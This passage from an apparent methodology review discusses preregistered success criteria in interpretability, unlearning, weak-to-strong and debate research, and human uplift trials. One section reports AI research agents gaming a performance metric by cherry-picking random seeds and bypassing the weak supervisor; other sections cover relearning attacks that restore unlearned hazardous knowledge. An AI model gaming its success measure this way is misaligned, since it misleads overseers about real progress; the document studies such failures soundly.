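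One of the reply's criticisms seems mistaken. Jørgensen and Hansen say that Wu and colleagues used a single steering strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues write that they chose the strength separately for each concept.

Both teams used the same scoring formula, but the first team's result was far below LoRA and the second's was about level with it. A plan that registers only the formula would still allow differences this large. It also has to say how the researchers will choose and label the features, and whether they will run every baseline on the same concepts.

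### Learning or drift

The researchers in these published studies announced their changes to the success criteria, so the changes were not metric drift. They moved from measuring reconstruction to measuring performance on useful tasks because they had learned more. This made success harder to achieve, and people who had put a lot of work into autoencoders openly argued for it. If anything, the field relied on reconstruction for too long. Subhash and Josh found that newer designs, which reconstruct activations better at a given sparsity, were not significantly better at probing.

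Jørgensen and Hansen also disclosed their change of labels, which Wu and colleagues had suggested in advance. But Jørgensen and Hansen's title claims that autoencoders "can outperform simple baselines", and a reader who saw only the title would not learn that prompting, the simplest baseline, still did best. The comparison on noisy datasets came closest to drift. If Kantamneni and Engels had published their first version of it, they would have reported whichever method happened to do best on the test data.

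Some researchers now defend autoencoders as tools for discovering unknown concepts instead of detecting known ones. That is a reasonable new hypothesis, but presenting it as the original aim would be HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known). No one can establish whether drifting success criteria influenced earlier papers, because those papers had no preregistered criteria.

### Criteria set by outsiders

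Someone outside the research team can set criteria even if the team registers none. In May 2024 Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher outside Anthropic, published probabilities for ten things that Anthropic's next paper on autoencoders might achieve. He later scored the paper by adding 1 − *p* for each item it achieved and subtracting *p* for each it did not, where *p* was the probability he had given that item.

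| Possible achievement | Probability | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Show examples of features that look meaningful | 99% | +0.01 |
| Edit the model in cases that suit the method | 95% | +0.05 |
| Give a hand-picked demonstration of a useful kind of task | 80% | +0.20 |
| Fine-tune through a few features and beat methods such as LoRA | 20% | −0.20 |
| Remove abilities the model does not need, without listing them | 20% | −0.20 |
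| Find and fix a harmful behaviour present in the autoencoder's training data | 25% | −0.25 |
| Find and fix a new fault absent from that data | 5% | −0.05 |
| Detect unusual inputs without special training | 15% | −0.15 |
| Train the model against attacks on its features | 10% | −0.10 |
| Make arbitrary edits by hand | 5% | −0.05 |

The three achievements added 0.26 to the score and the seven failures subtracted 1.00, for a total of −0.74. This equals the number of achievements, 3, minus the sum of the probabilities, 3.74. Casper had expected between three and four successes and concluded that the paper had fallen short.

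The total is weak evidence for that conclusion. If Casper's probabilities were right and the ten outcomes were independent, a paper would score −0.74 or lower about 43 per cent of the time. The pattern of results is more informative. The paper achieved the three outcomes that Casper had rated at 80 per cent or more, all of which were demonstrations on cases the researchers could choose. It achieved none of the seven harder outcomes, which he had rated at 25 per cent or less. Casper had published the list beforehand, so he could not have invented the harder tests after reading the paper.

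His second list, later that year, covered the next autoencoder paper from Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Every item now required results competitive with suitable baselines:

- finding and fixing a harmful behaviour present in the autoencoder's training data (60 per cent)
- finding new attacks on the model (20 per cent)
- detecting anomalies (20 per cent)
- fixing a harmful behaviour clearly absent from the training data (15 per cent)
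- fine-tuning through a few features (15 per cent)
- making arbitrary edits (15 per cent)
- attacking the model through its features, or training it to resist such attacks (10 per cent)
- making the model robust against harmful behaviours absent from the training data (10 per cent)

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected that "the next paper" was a fragile criterion because it depends on how a team divides its work into publications. His team would probably publish any one of these results on its own, and might also publish a negative result. He recommended asking what would happen by a given date instead. Casper accepted part of the objection. His probabilities implied an average of 1.65 achievements per paper, and he promised not to complain if the next paper did one thing very well.

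The Google DeepMind team's 2025 report illustrates Shah's point. Smith and colleagues published their negative results as a set of notes that they "didn't consider a good fit for turning into a paper", so the most important evidence of the following year might not count under Casper's wording.

Neel Nanda, also of Google DeepMind, had already opened a public forecasting market on whether anyone would use autoencoders or a similar technique on a practical task within a year and beat the baselines. The market stood at 63 per cent when Casper wrote, and he thought that too low. The outcome doesn't seem to have been reported in the research literature, and the evidence would have been open to dispute. Smith and colleagues, including Nanda, mention a success against baselines in stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for matching patterns in text, but they consider such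 settings niche or contrived. Anyone who opens a market on this question needs to specify in advance whether a niche task counts.

In 2023 Alex Turner, Ulisse Mini and Peli Grietzer asked readers to predict what they would find inside a network trained to reach cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese had always been near the top-right corner. Readers estimated the probability that the team could edit the network so that it reached the cheese 50, 70, 90 or 99 per cent less often, while its visits to the corner fell by no more than a quarter. They also predicted whether a linear probe halfway through the network could locate the cheese with more than 70 per cent accuracy, and whether the network had one goal or several. By asking about four reductions, the team avoided picking a single threshold before anyone knew what was realistic.

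The team had finished its first experiments by then, so only the readers were predicting blind, although the researchers had recorded private predictions as they worked. They promised to publish the results, impressive or not. They later reported that the network pursued several goals depending on context, and that eleven of its internal channels tracked the cheese and could be changed to partly control where the network went. The first finding favours the readers who had predicted several goals. But the question was whether the team "will conclude" that there were several, so the answer depended on the researchers' own judgement, which mattered much less for the numerical questions.

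### Thresholds registered by the researchers

Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* proposes a standard procedure called Predict-Intervene-Validate. Researchers first derive a prediction from their explanation, register it before generating any test data, and test it on models they have not examined. They then change the supposed mechanism directly, with controls, to see whether the behaviour changes as expected. Finally, they test the claim under new conditions without adjusting any settings.

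Bugaud tried the procedure on a mechanism in Elman networks, a simple early kind of recurrent network. At first, 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses failed their registered thresholds. That count helps readers because, if each hypothesis had a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, two or more of the 15 would pass about 17 per cent of the time. In later tests, blind predictions on 300 new models reached an AUROC of 0.97. All 393 direct interventions had the expected effect, as did all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale. These results make luck an unlikely explanation for the surviving claim. However, one person designed the procedure, set the thresholds and ran the trial, on networks far simpler than a language model.

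Registered thresholds can also become less binding during a study. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), an independent researcher's preprint that has not been peer reviewed, sets four thresholds for a complete description of a tiny transformer that checks whether brackets match. The description had to reproduce the model's outputs almost exactly, match its weights, and predict, with a correlation above 0.99, the effects of altering and of removing individual parts. The study was self-registered, with no outside registrar or reviewer, as was another 2026 study whose two predictions about what probes would find both failed.

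The planned method of predicting those effects did badly, with correlations between −0.63 and 0.59 on five trained models. McCann replaced it with a method whose predictions equal the measured effects by mathematical identity, so both correlation tests pass automatically. The weights also match automatically, because McCann abandoned the plan to write the description independently and built it from the trained model's weights. Only the test of outputs could still fail, and it did, with an error 1.74 times the threshold. When McCann applied the description to separately trained copies of the model, the correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69, a clear failure.

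McCann discloses all of this and tells readers not to treat the automatic passes as evidence. But the paper calls a different change, to a training penalty, the project's "one deviation" from its original plan. The new prediction method and the new way of building the description were also deviations, and they weakened the tests more.

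## Success criteria in unlearning research

Unlike interpretability researchers, unlearning researchers can in principle check their results against a correct answer, a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data or knowledge. Retraining a large model is usually too expensive, so most researchers use cheaper measures. Many also have goals for which a retrained model isn't the right comparison.

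### Three claims under one name

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers use the word "unlearning" for goals that need different tests. The strictest claim is that the treated model is equivalent to a retrained one. Let *D* be the training data and *F* the forget set, the part that the model should lose. Training involves chance, so retraining without *F* gives a slightly different model each time, and the comparison is between distributions of models:

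Dist(treated models, models retrained on *D* without *F*) ≤ τ.

The researcher has to choose the measure of distance and the permitted gap τ. The distance might be between the models' weights or between their answers to a set of prompts.

A weaker claim is that the model no longer states the knowledge when asked. A refusal, a false answer or an output filter can each achieve this, and any of them may be enough for a company that runs the model on its own servers. None of them shows that the data no longer influences the model. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for equivalence with a retrained model and give the other goals names such as suppression, editing and refusal.

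A team that publishes its weights needs a third claim, that nobody can recover the knowledge. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by asking what would happen if a fact had been different. If the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, and the model had learned that date, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different. Formally, the weights after unlearning, *U*(θ), should contain no information about the answer *Y*, written *I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0. Nobody can calculate this information for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by trying to recover the facts.

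A model can satisfy one claim about unlearning and fail another. For example, a model that refuses every question scores zero on questions about the removed material, but it behaves very differently from a model retrained without that material, which may still answer some of those questions from general knowledge.

### What each measure can test

| Measure | How researchers obtain it | Claim it tests |
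|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on forgotten material | Ask questions about it | The model no longer states the knowledge |
| Accuracy on retained material | Ask about other subjects | None of the three, but it shows what the treatment cost |
| Membership inference | Guess from the model's confidence whether an item was in the training data | Equivalence with a retrained model |
| Distance from a retrained model | Compare the two models' answers or probabilities | Equivalence with a retrained model |
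| Speed of relearning | Train on the forgotten material again and track the error | Nobody can recover the knowledge |
| Internal traces | Read the model's activations or copy them into another model | Nobody can recover the knowledge |

When researchers test unlearning with membership inference, they often use the AUROC of a model retrained without the forgotten data as the target. They use this instead of 0.5, the score for random guessing, because the unseen items used for comparison usually differ from the forgotten ones in other ways. An unlearned model can miss the target by forgetting too much, because unusually low confidence on the forgotten items also helps an attacker distinguish them from unseen ones.

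Speed of relearning is harder to define. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, point out that earlier studies timed it in seconds, which reveals little about how the model learns. They instead add up the excess error at each step of relearning:

delay = Σ (error after *t* steps − error once relearning is complete).

A larger total means slower relearning. For ordinary gradient descent, Tran and Woo prove that the delay can't exceed the model's current excess loss multiplied by a measure of how hard the loss is to minimise. A method might therefore score well by making further training harder while leaving the information in place. Deeb and Roger had already warned that relearning time is a poor guide for methods designed to slow retraining. Tran and Woo designed their method to increase the delay, so its good score on that measure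 is weaker evidence than a good score on an independent one.

### When the measures disagree

In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) made image classifiers forget one kind of object. They then trained a linear probe, in effect a new final layer, on the classifiers' internal features. The table shows accuracy on the forgotten kind for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs of 10 and 100 kinds of object. SalUn is an unlearning method that changes only the weights most relevant to the forgotten images.

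| Model | CIFAR-10, output | CIFAR-10, probe | CIFAR-100, output | CIFAR-100, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 94.0% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| Treated with SalUn | 0.0% | 92.6% | 0.0% | 77.8% |
| Retrained without the class | 0.0% | 77.4% | 0.0% | 85.2% |

On CIFAR-10, SalUn fully passes the output test, but the probe recovers nearly all the original accuracy. Gao and colleagues conclude that such methods mostly disconnect the final layer from features that survive. However, the probe also reached 77 per cent on a model retrained without the class, because features learned from other images are enough to identify it. The evidence against SalUn is therefore the 15-point gap between the two probe accuracies. On CIFAR-100, the retrained model scored higher than SalUn, so a plan that only required low probe accuracy would have rejected the ideal model.

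Two internal measures can also contradict each other. In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. To compute their unlearning depth score, they copy the retrained model's activations at one layer into the original model and measure how much less probable the right answer becomes. They repeat this with the treated model's activations, then divide the second drop by the first to get the share of the knowledge erased at that layer. A weighted average over layers gives a score from 0 (intact) to 1 (erased).

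One treated model had learned to prefer "I don't know" to the answer "historical fiction". The logit lens, which decodes each layer through a fixed final layer, gave an erasure score of 0.801, but the unlearning depth score was 0.209. Lee and colleagues explain that the treatment had distorted the activations so much that the fixed decoder failed, but the original model's later layers could still use them. They chose this example to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how common such large gaps are.

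In the comparison of whole methods, membership inference and depth scores disagree in both directions. NPO scored 0.875 on membership inference, where 1 matches the retrained model, but only 0.619 on depth. UNDIAL scored 0.091 on membership inference and 0.871 on depth. A depth threshold of 0.77 best separated models with the knowledge from models without it, so UNDIAL would pass on depth and NPO would fail.

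Retraining often reverses unlearning that looked successful in a model's outputs. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), a model treated with RMU, which scrambles activations on dangerous topics, regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on biology and cybersecurity questions after retraining, and one treated with a variant called Adaptive-RMU regained 30. Models that regained little had mostly lost their general abilities too, and would have looked the most secure without a limit on that loss. *BLADE* (2026) introduces a method that scored 0.970 out of 1 in one TOFU test judged by a language model, but reports that the method performs worse after a single pass of retraining on the forgotten material.

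The result can also depend on the data. *UNO* (2025) applied the same brief further training to image generators that had undergone unlearning and to a baseline retrained without the forgotten class. Every unlearned generator then produced less of the forgotten class than the baseline on handwritten digits, but more on photographs of faces. A preregistered plan that specified only the digits would have missed the failure on faces, though each figure comes from a single run.

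### Testing the metrics themselves

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, tested 12 metrics on models whose knowledge they controlled. They trained 30 models with a set of TOFU facts and 30 without, then measured how well each metric separated the two groups. None of these 60 models had gone through an unlearning treatment, and a metric that separates them perfectly might still be wrong about models that have. They therefore also checked, on treated models, whether a metric's result stayed the same after storing the weights at lower precision or after one pass of retraining on the forgotten facts.

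The truth ratio, which compares the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer, separated the groups best (0.95) but scored only 0.43 on retraining. Extraction strength had the best overall score, at 0.85. It measures how little of an answer the model must be given to complete the rest exactly.

Lee and colleagues repeated the exercise with 20 metrics and a different scoring formula, and their own depth score came first with 0.951. Dorna and colleagues had penalised a metric when its score moved towards "knowledge present" after the weights were compressed, but Lee and colleagues penalised movement in either direction. The change was reasonable, because compression can garble a model's text and so lower any score based on matching words, whether or not the knowledge is there. One word-matching metric fell from 0.72 in the first study to 0.21 in the second, although the two studies also used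 different sets of treated models. The depth score also separated the two groups best (0.971), a result the new formula doesn't affect. Extraction strength did well in both studies, so it is a sensible choice for a team that can examine only outputs. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) has since extended the same tests to models that handle images as well as text.

Dorna and colleagues also ranked eight unlearning methods by the harmonic mean of their scores for forgetting, privacy and general ability, then ranked them again without the privacy score. The privacy score measures how closely a method matches the retrained model on membership inference. The table shows four of the methods. The last figure for the retrained model is calculated from its separate scores.

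| Method | Score with privacy | Rank of 8 | Score without privacy | Rank of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.53 | 1 | 0.49 | 6 |
| RMU | 0.52 | 2 | 0.53 | 5 |
| AltPO | 0.15 | 4 (joint) | 0.76 | 2 |
| GradDiff | 0.009 | 8 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Retrained model | 0.58 | – | 0.47 | – |

GradDiff pushes the model away from the answers it should forget while training it on everything else. It scored 0.97 for forgetting, compared with 0.31 for a model retrained without those answers, so it suppressed them far more than retraining did. This is a success if the claim is that the model no longer states the knowledge, but a failure if the claim is that it matches the retrained model. Without the privacy score, the retrained model would rank below six of the eight methods.

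Even with the claim settled, how researchers tune a method can change its rank. When Lee and colleagues ranked the same eight methods with privacy included, GradDiff scored 0.686 and came fifth, probably mainly because they chose each method's settings by the full score. Dorna and colleagues had chosen settings by forgetting and general ability alone, because a developer wouldn't normally have the retrained model that the privacy score requires.

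### Recovering knowledge or teaching it again

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that a recovery test may itself put the knowledge into the model. They took Phi-1.5, which was released before the TOFU benchmark, and trained it on some four-option questions about TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy also rose on held-out questions that should have been unrelated, so the benchmark seems to contain patterns that reveal answers. They also estimate that an optimised prompt of 100 tokens can hold about 1,500 bits, slightly more than an attacker would need to encode the answers recovered in one well-known test. This calculation does not establish that the prompt actually contains those answers.

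Re-teaching can't explain every recovery. Feng and colleagues themselves cite an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which a model treated with RMU scored 29.9 per cent on nearly 1,300 biology questions. After training on five examples from the material it was meant to keep, it scored 62.4 per cent, close to the untreated model's 64.4 per cent. Five examples can't supply the answers to hundreds of questions, though they might restore a model's ability to handle the multiple-choice format. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) restored almost all of the original performance by training on unrelated data.

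To avoid this problem, Deeb and Roger chose facts that don't help anyone guess one another. They applied each unlearning method to all the facts, then retrained the model on 628 of them and tested it on another 157. For facts learned in pretraining, retraining restored at least 88 per cent of the original accuracy for every method that kept general performance nearly intact. The design works only if the same retraining doesn't help a model that never knew the facts, which a team can check.

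### A complete plan

The unlearning team wants to publish its model's weights, so its claim has to be about whether the removed knowledge can be recovered. Suppose it uses a model small enough to train twice, once with a collection of chemistry texts and once without. It writes 5,000 four-option questions about facts in those texts that are unrelated to one another. The team applies the unlearning treatment to all the texts, but may use only 4,000 of the questions to tune it.

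| Item | What the team registers |
|---|---|
| Claim | The treatment removes the facts, so the retraining below can't restore them |
| Reference model | The copy trained without the chemistry texts |
| Retraining | Three passes over the 4,000 questions at each of five learning rates, counting the highest accuracy for every model |
| Primary metric | Accuracy on the other 1,000 questions after retraining |
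| Success threshold | At most 5 points above the reference model after the same retraining |
| General ability | A loss of at most 5 points on a general-knowledge test |
| Validity check | The untreated model scores at least 55 per cent, and the reference model at most 32 per cent after retraining |
| Secondary measure | Accuracy on the 1,000 questions before retraining, with a pass mark of 27.5 per cent |
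| Kill criterion | Stop work and withdraw the claim if general ability falls too far, or if retraining closes more than half the gap between the reference and untreated models |

The primary metric is the final accuracy, not the number of points regained. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) observes that the gain is hard to interpret when methods start from different accuracies. The plan also has to define the permitted loss of accuracy exactly. Deeb and Roger allowed a loss of 5 per cent of the original accuracy, which is three percentage points, not five, for a model that starts at 60 per cent. If the reference model fails the validity check, retraining has taught the model something new, and the test is void whatever the treated model scores.

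The team then gets these results:

| Test | Untreated | Treated | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, before retraining | 64% | 26% | 25% |
| Chemistry, after retraining | 66% | 58% | 28% |
| General knowledge | 61% | 58% | 61% |

The treatment fails under the plan because the treated model scored 58 per cent after retraining, above the limit of 33. Retraining also closed 30 of the 38 points (79 per cent) between the reference and untreated models, so the team has to withdraw the claim and stop. The team can't attribute the recovery to re-teaching, because the same retraining added only three points to the reference model's score. It can still report the secondary result, that the treated model no longer answers the questions when asked directly.

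Without a plan, the team could have made accuracy before retraining its main result. It could then have reported, correctly, that the treatment removed 97 per cent of the model's advantage over one that had never read the texts, while lowering general knowledge by three points. If a reviewer had asked for a recovery test, the team could have stopped retraining after a tenth of the planned steps. If accuracy was still 31 per cent at that point, reporting that figure would have made the model look resistant to retraining.

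A poorly chosen formula could also distort the result. Deeb and Roger's recovery rate divides the treated model's accuracy after retraining by the original model's, which here gives 58/66, or 88 per cent. But the reference model, which never knew the facts, would get 28/66, or 42 per cent, mostly through guessing. For four-option questions, using the reference model's score as the baseline for recovery, as the kill criterion does, is clearer.

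### Whether a recovery test goes out of date

A model that passes the tests in this plan might fail against a retraining method that someone invents six months later. Existing retraining methods already give different results. Pal (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, compared twelve unlearning methods and found that their weaknesses differ greatly between retraining on the forgotten subject and retraining on something else. Doshi and Stickland raised accuracy more than tenfold in some cases just by rephrasing questions or putting five examples in the prompt. The team's plan includes neither test.

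If a team claims only what it tested, a later attack wouldn't make its claim false. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) retrained a treated model on two of five topics and asked 60 questions about the other three. The model answered 3 correctly after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. These results support the claim that up to 1,000 steps of this retraining recover little. A later attack could still disprove the broader claim in the paper's subtitle, "almost irreversible forgetting".

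Even an old recovery test remains useful for ruling out unlearning methods, because a new attack can overturn a pass but not a failure. The treated model that reached 58 per cent, for example, will still have failed when better attacks exist.

A claim limited to the registered tests is less useful for deciding whether to publish a model's weights, because people who download them won't limit themselves to those tests. The team could promise to repeat the evaluation a year later, using the strongest published attack that fits a fixed computing budget, and to withdraw its claim if the model fails. Withdrawing the claim would warn other teams about the method, but people who had already downloaded the weights would still have them.

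## Success criteria in oversight research and human trials

An unlearning team may have to train a second model as a reference for what counts as success. Oversight researchers can get a reference more easily, because they choose questions whose answers they already know and hide those answers from the supervisor. The supervisor, either a person or a small model, is worse at the task than the system being supervised. The experiment imitates a future in which people must check work they could not have done themselves.

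In weak-to-strong training, a small model learns a task from correct labels and then labels new examples, making some mistakes. A larger model trains on those labels, and researchers check whether it outperforms the small model. In a debate, two strong models argue for different answers, and a judge decides which is right.

### Performance gap recovered

The usual measure for weak-to-strong training comes from Burns and colleagues, who introduced it in 2023. As *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) explains, it combines three scores. "Weak" is the small teacher's score, "result" is the score of the strong model trained on the teacher's labels, and "ceiling" is the score of the same strong model trained on correct labels. Performance gap recovered (PGR) is then

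PGR = (result − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

A PGR of 0 means that the strong model does no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means that it does as well as it would have if trained on correct labels. The three invented experiments below show how easily the ratio can mislead.

| Weak | Result | Ceiling | Gain in points | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 70 | 80 | 10 | 50% |
| 60 | 61.5 | 62 | 1.5 | 75% |
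| 62 | 61 | 60 | −1 | 50% |

The second experiment has the highest PGR, but a gain of 1.5 points could easily be luck on a test of 500 questions. In the third, the strong model does worse than its teacher, yet PGR is 50 per cent because the numerator and denominator are both negative. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats PGR as invalid whenever the weak model beats the ceiling.

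Dividing by a small gap also magnifies random error. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) reports an accuracy of 77.5 ± 0.9 per cent and a PGR of 42.1 ± 4.2 per cent for one strong model. The gap was about 21 points. If it had been two points, the same error in accuracy would have produced an error of ± 45 points in the PGR, before counting error in the other two scores.

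Researchers who use several teachers have to decide how to combine them. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* calculates a PGR for each teacher and averages them. If the teachers score 60 and 76, the ceiling is 80 and the strong model scores 78, the two PGRs are 90 and 50 per cent and the average is 70. A comparison with only the better teacher would give 50. Averaging can also reverse a ranking. In the study, a method with five teachers had higher accuracy than one with three (85.3 against 85.0 per cent) but a lower PGR (75.4 against 75.6). Those differences are too small to matter, but a team that had registered only "we will report the better method" could have reported either method.

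PGR also leaves out the obvious alternative of training the strong model on a few correct labels, without the weak teacher. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) therefore adds a second ratio, which divides the error of a strong model trained on the few correct labels by the error of one trained on the weak labels. Suppose the teacher's error is 40 per cent, the error of the strong model trained on its labels is 30 and the ceiling's is 20, so PGR is 50 per cent. If training on the few correct labels would have given an error of 25 per cent, the second ratio is 25/30, or 0.83. A value below 1 means the team would have done better without the weak teacher.

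*Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) reports that differences in PGR between weak models offered no meaningful insight, and uses test accuracy in the main text instead. Its method beats the simple alternative on both measures, and the appendix gives the PGR figures, so readers can check that the switch did not create the result. A registered plan would have shown which measure the researchers originally meant to use.

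### Giving the metric to AI agents

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used PGR as its only measure of success. The team gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the goal of raising PGR on a dataset of people's preferences between chat replies. Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five days and 800 combined hours of work.

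The human and agent searches were far from equal. Two people working eight-hour days for a week put in about 112 hours, and they tuned known methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues report that the agents repeatedly cherry-picked random seeds, among other tricks. They found that limiting submissions suppressed such tricks only if the limit was very strict, around ten submissions in hundreds of hours.

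Some tricks raised the score without using any oversight. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct, so it told the strong model to choose that answer and ignored the teacher. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries. Such tricks are examples of Goodhart's law rather than metric drift, so preregistering PGR would not have prevented them.

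Tests on new material give a better idea of what the agents had found. Their best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, with the code score still about double that of the human-tuned methods. Their second-best scored 0.75 on maths but worsened performance on code. The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, and it gained half a point, within the noise. Anthropic describes this as a trial of the agents' most effective method, but in their fuller account Wen and colleagues identify it as one with a PGR of 0.78, well below the best method's 0.97. The best method's value at that scale therefore remains unknown.

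### Judge accuracy in debates

Debate researchers can use a simpler measure, judge accuracy, which is the share of questions the judge answers correctly. This avoids the problem of a shrinking denominator, but a figure such as 72 per cent means little unless the researcher says what to compare it with. In the invented results below, a judge answers questions about a story that only the debaters have read.

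| Help the judge receives | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| One adviser, told which answer to defend | 56% |
| One adviser, free to choose an answer | 76% |
| A debate | 72% |
| The full story | 92% |

Debate scores 16 points higher than the adviser with an assigned answer and 12 points higher than no help, but four points lower than the adviser who may choose which answer to argue for. All three comparisons are legitimate, and each suits a different claim. The adviser with an assigned answer is the right baseline for testing whether debate protects a judge from a dishonest adviser. To recommend debate over asking the strong model directly, the team has to show that debate beats the adviser who may choose.

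Converting these scores to PGR also requires choosing a ceiling. If the ceiling is accuracy with the full story, debate recovers 12 of 32 points, or 38 per cent. If it is the strong model's own accuracy, say 80 per cent, debate recovers 12 of 20 points, or 60 per cent. A debate plan therefore has to specify the adviser's instructions, the baseline and the ceiling. Accuracy also counts hesitant and confident mistakes the same, so a team that wants judges to know when to seek a second opinion would have to register a measure of confidence too.

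### Judges that agree with each other

Developers increasingly use language models as judges, often in panels. When the judges disagree, an unclear rubric (the written marking instructions) is a plausible cause. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether repairing the rubric makes a panel more reliable. They split each rubric into small clauses, found the clauses on which five judges disagreed most, and had one of the judges, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrite them. As a control, they rewrote an equal number of other clauses chosen at random.

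They used human ratings only to evaluate the outcome, and they registered agreement between judges and agreement with people as separate primary measures. They measured agreement between judges with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. A change in alpha counted as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95 per cent interval excluded zero. The table shows the change from the original rubric, with intervals in brackets. Each dataset has its own measure of agreement with people, so the figures in the last column are not comparable.

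| Material judged | Agreement between judges | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| Medical conversations | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| Everyday dialogue | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

On news summaries, the judges agreed more with each other but not detectably more with the human experts. Rewriting the random clauses instead barely changed the judges' agreement, so choosing the contested clauses mattered. Han and Kim suggest that the editor may resolve an ambiguity with a reading that all the judges can share but the human raters never held. If they had registered agreement between judges as their only success criterion, they could have reported a clear success.

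The threshold also affected the dialogue result, where agreement between judges changed by only about half the required amount. The interval excludes zero, so a looser rule would have counted this as a second success. On medical conversations, agreement with people fell, and that interval excludes zero too. Han and Kim do not claim that the fall is significant, because it loses significance when they correct for nine primary tests. This correction guards well against false successes, but here it also made a possible harm easier to overlook. Han and Kim did not test for equivalence, and say their results are not evidence that nothing changed.

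The researchers registered the plan themselves, as a tagged commit in their own repository. They list their later changes, one of which relaxed a threshold after a judge failed to meet it. Each judge had to pass a check on obviously good and bad answers, and Claude Haiku 4.5 failed by giving one pair the same score. The researchers then allowed one tie. This change determined which models were on the panel, but it could not have been fitted to the main results because no judge had yet scored the evaluation data. Three of the five judges were Claude models, including the one that rewrote the clauses, which is a weakness no plan would have fixed.

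### Asking a model about itself

A supervisor might also ask a model how it would behave. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared such answers with measured behaviour in nine evaluations, including tests of giving in to a user's pushback and lying under pressure. When models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions about themselves had an average correlation of 0.04 with what they did. Seeing the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but asking the same models about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28. The models seemed to know how AI assistants tend to behave but little about themselves in particular.

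Blandfort and Pawar developed their methods on one part of the data and held out the rest for testing. Before scoring any prediction on the test data, they wrote down 13 expected outcomes. For each, they stated a direction, limits derived from the development results by fixed rules, and the wording they would use if it failed. They then ran the test once. Nine outcomes held, one held in part, and three did not hold.

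Two of the three failures were patterns that had looked convincing in the development data.

| Expected pattern | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Models predict their own harmful choices better than other models' | +0.21 | −0.11 |
| Models predict their own exam accuracy better than other models' | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| Showing a scenario writer the real test questions improves forecasts made from its scenarios | +0.22 | −0.01 |

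The first two rows belong to a single registered outcome. A paper based on the development data alone could have claimed that models have real self-knowledge in two areas. In the remaining failure, Blandfort and Pawar expected to show that frontier models' self-reports were not meaningfully better than smaller models', but the interval for the difference (−0.12 to +0.17) was too wide to establish this.

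A score of nine out of thirteen is hard to interpret because the tests were not equally demanding. One required a correlation below 0.5, and the result was 0.25. Another required forecasts based on newly written scenarios to correlate below 0.12 with behaviour, and the result was 0.105. This counts as a pass because the plan specified the eight evaluations used. Adding the ninth, as the paper's main results do, raises the correlation to 0.14, which would have failed.

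The abstract overstates the support for one finding when it describes as "robust" a tendency for models to rate themselves more flatteringly than AI agents in general. The registered prediction, which held, was only that models would understate their own rates. Blandfort and Pawar added the comparison with other agents after seeing the test results, as they say in the body of the paper. The comparison is therefore exploratory, though the effect may well be real because it is large compared with its margin of error (−0.15, with an interval from −0.19 to −0.11).

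### A trial with 153 novices

Clinical trial methods apply most directly to experiments with human participants. Researchers can assign participants at random, hide the assignments from whoever assesses the results, and register a primary endpoint. A long trial is also difficult to run in secret and register afterwards.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a trial to test whether language models help beginners acquire laboratory skills that could be misused. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks. One group had the internet, and the other also had the leading models of mid-2025. The primary endpoint was completion of three core tasks, which four of the 77 people with language models achieved (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent).

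Hong and colleagues report that they registered the trial on AsPredicted before participants began, including the primary endpoint and a one-sided test for a benefit from the models. They registered the detailed analysis plan after the trial had started but before unblinding, when the analysts learn who was in which group. This plan is not strictly a preregistration, because some data already existed. But it offers much of the same protection, since blinded analysts can't tell which choice would favour which group.

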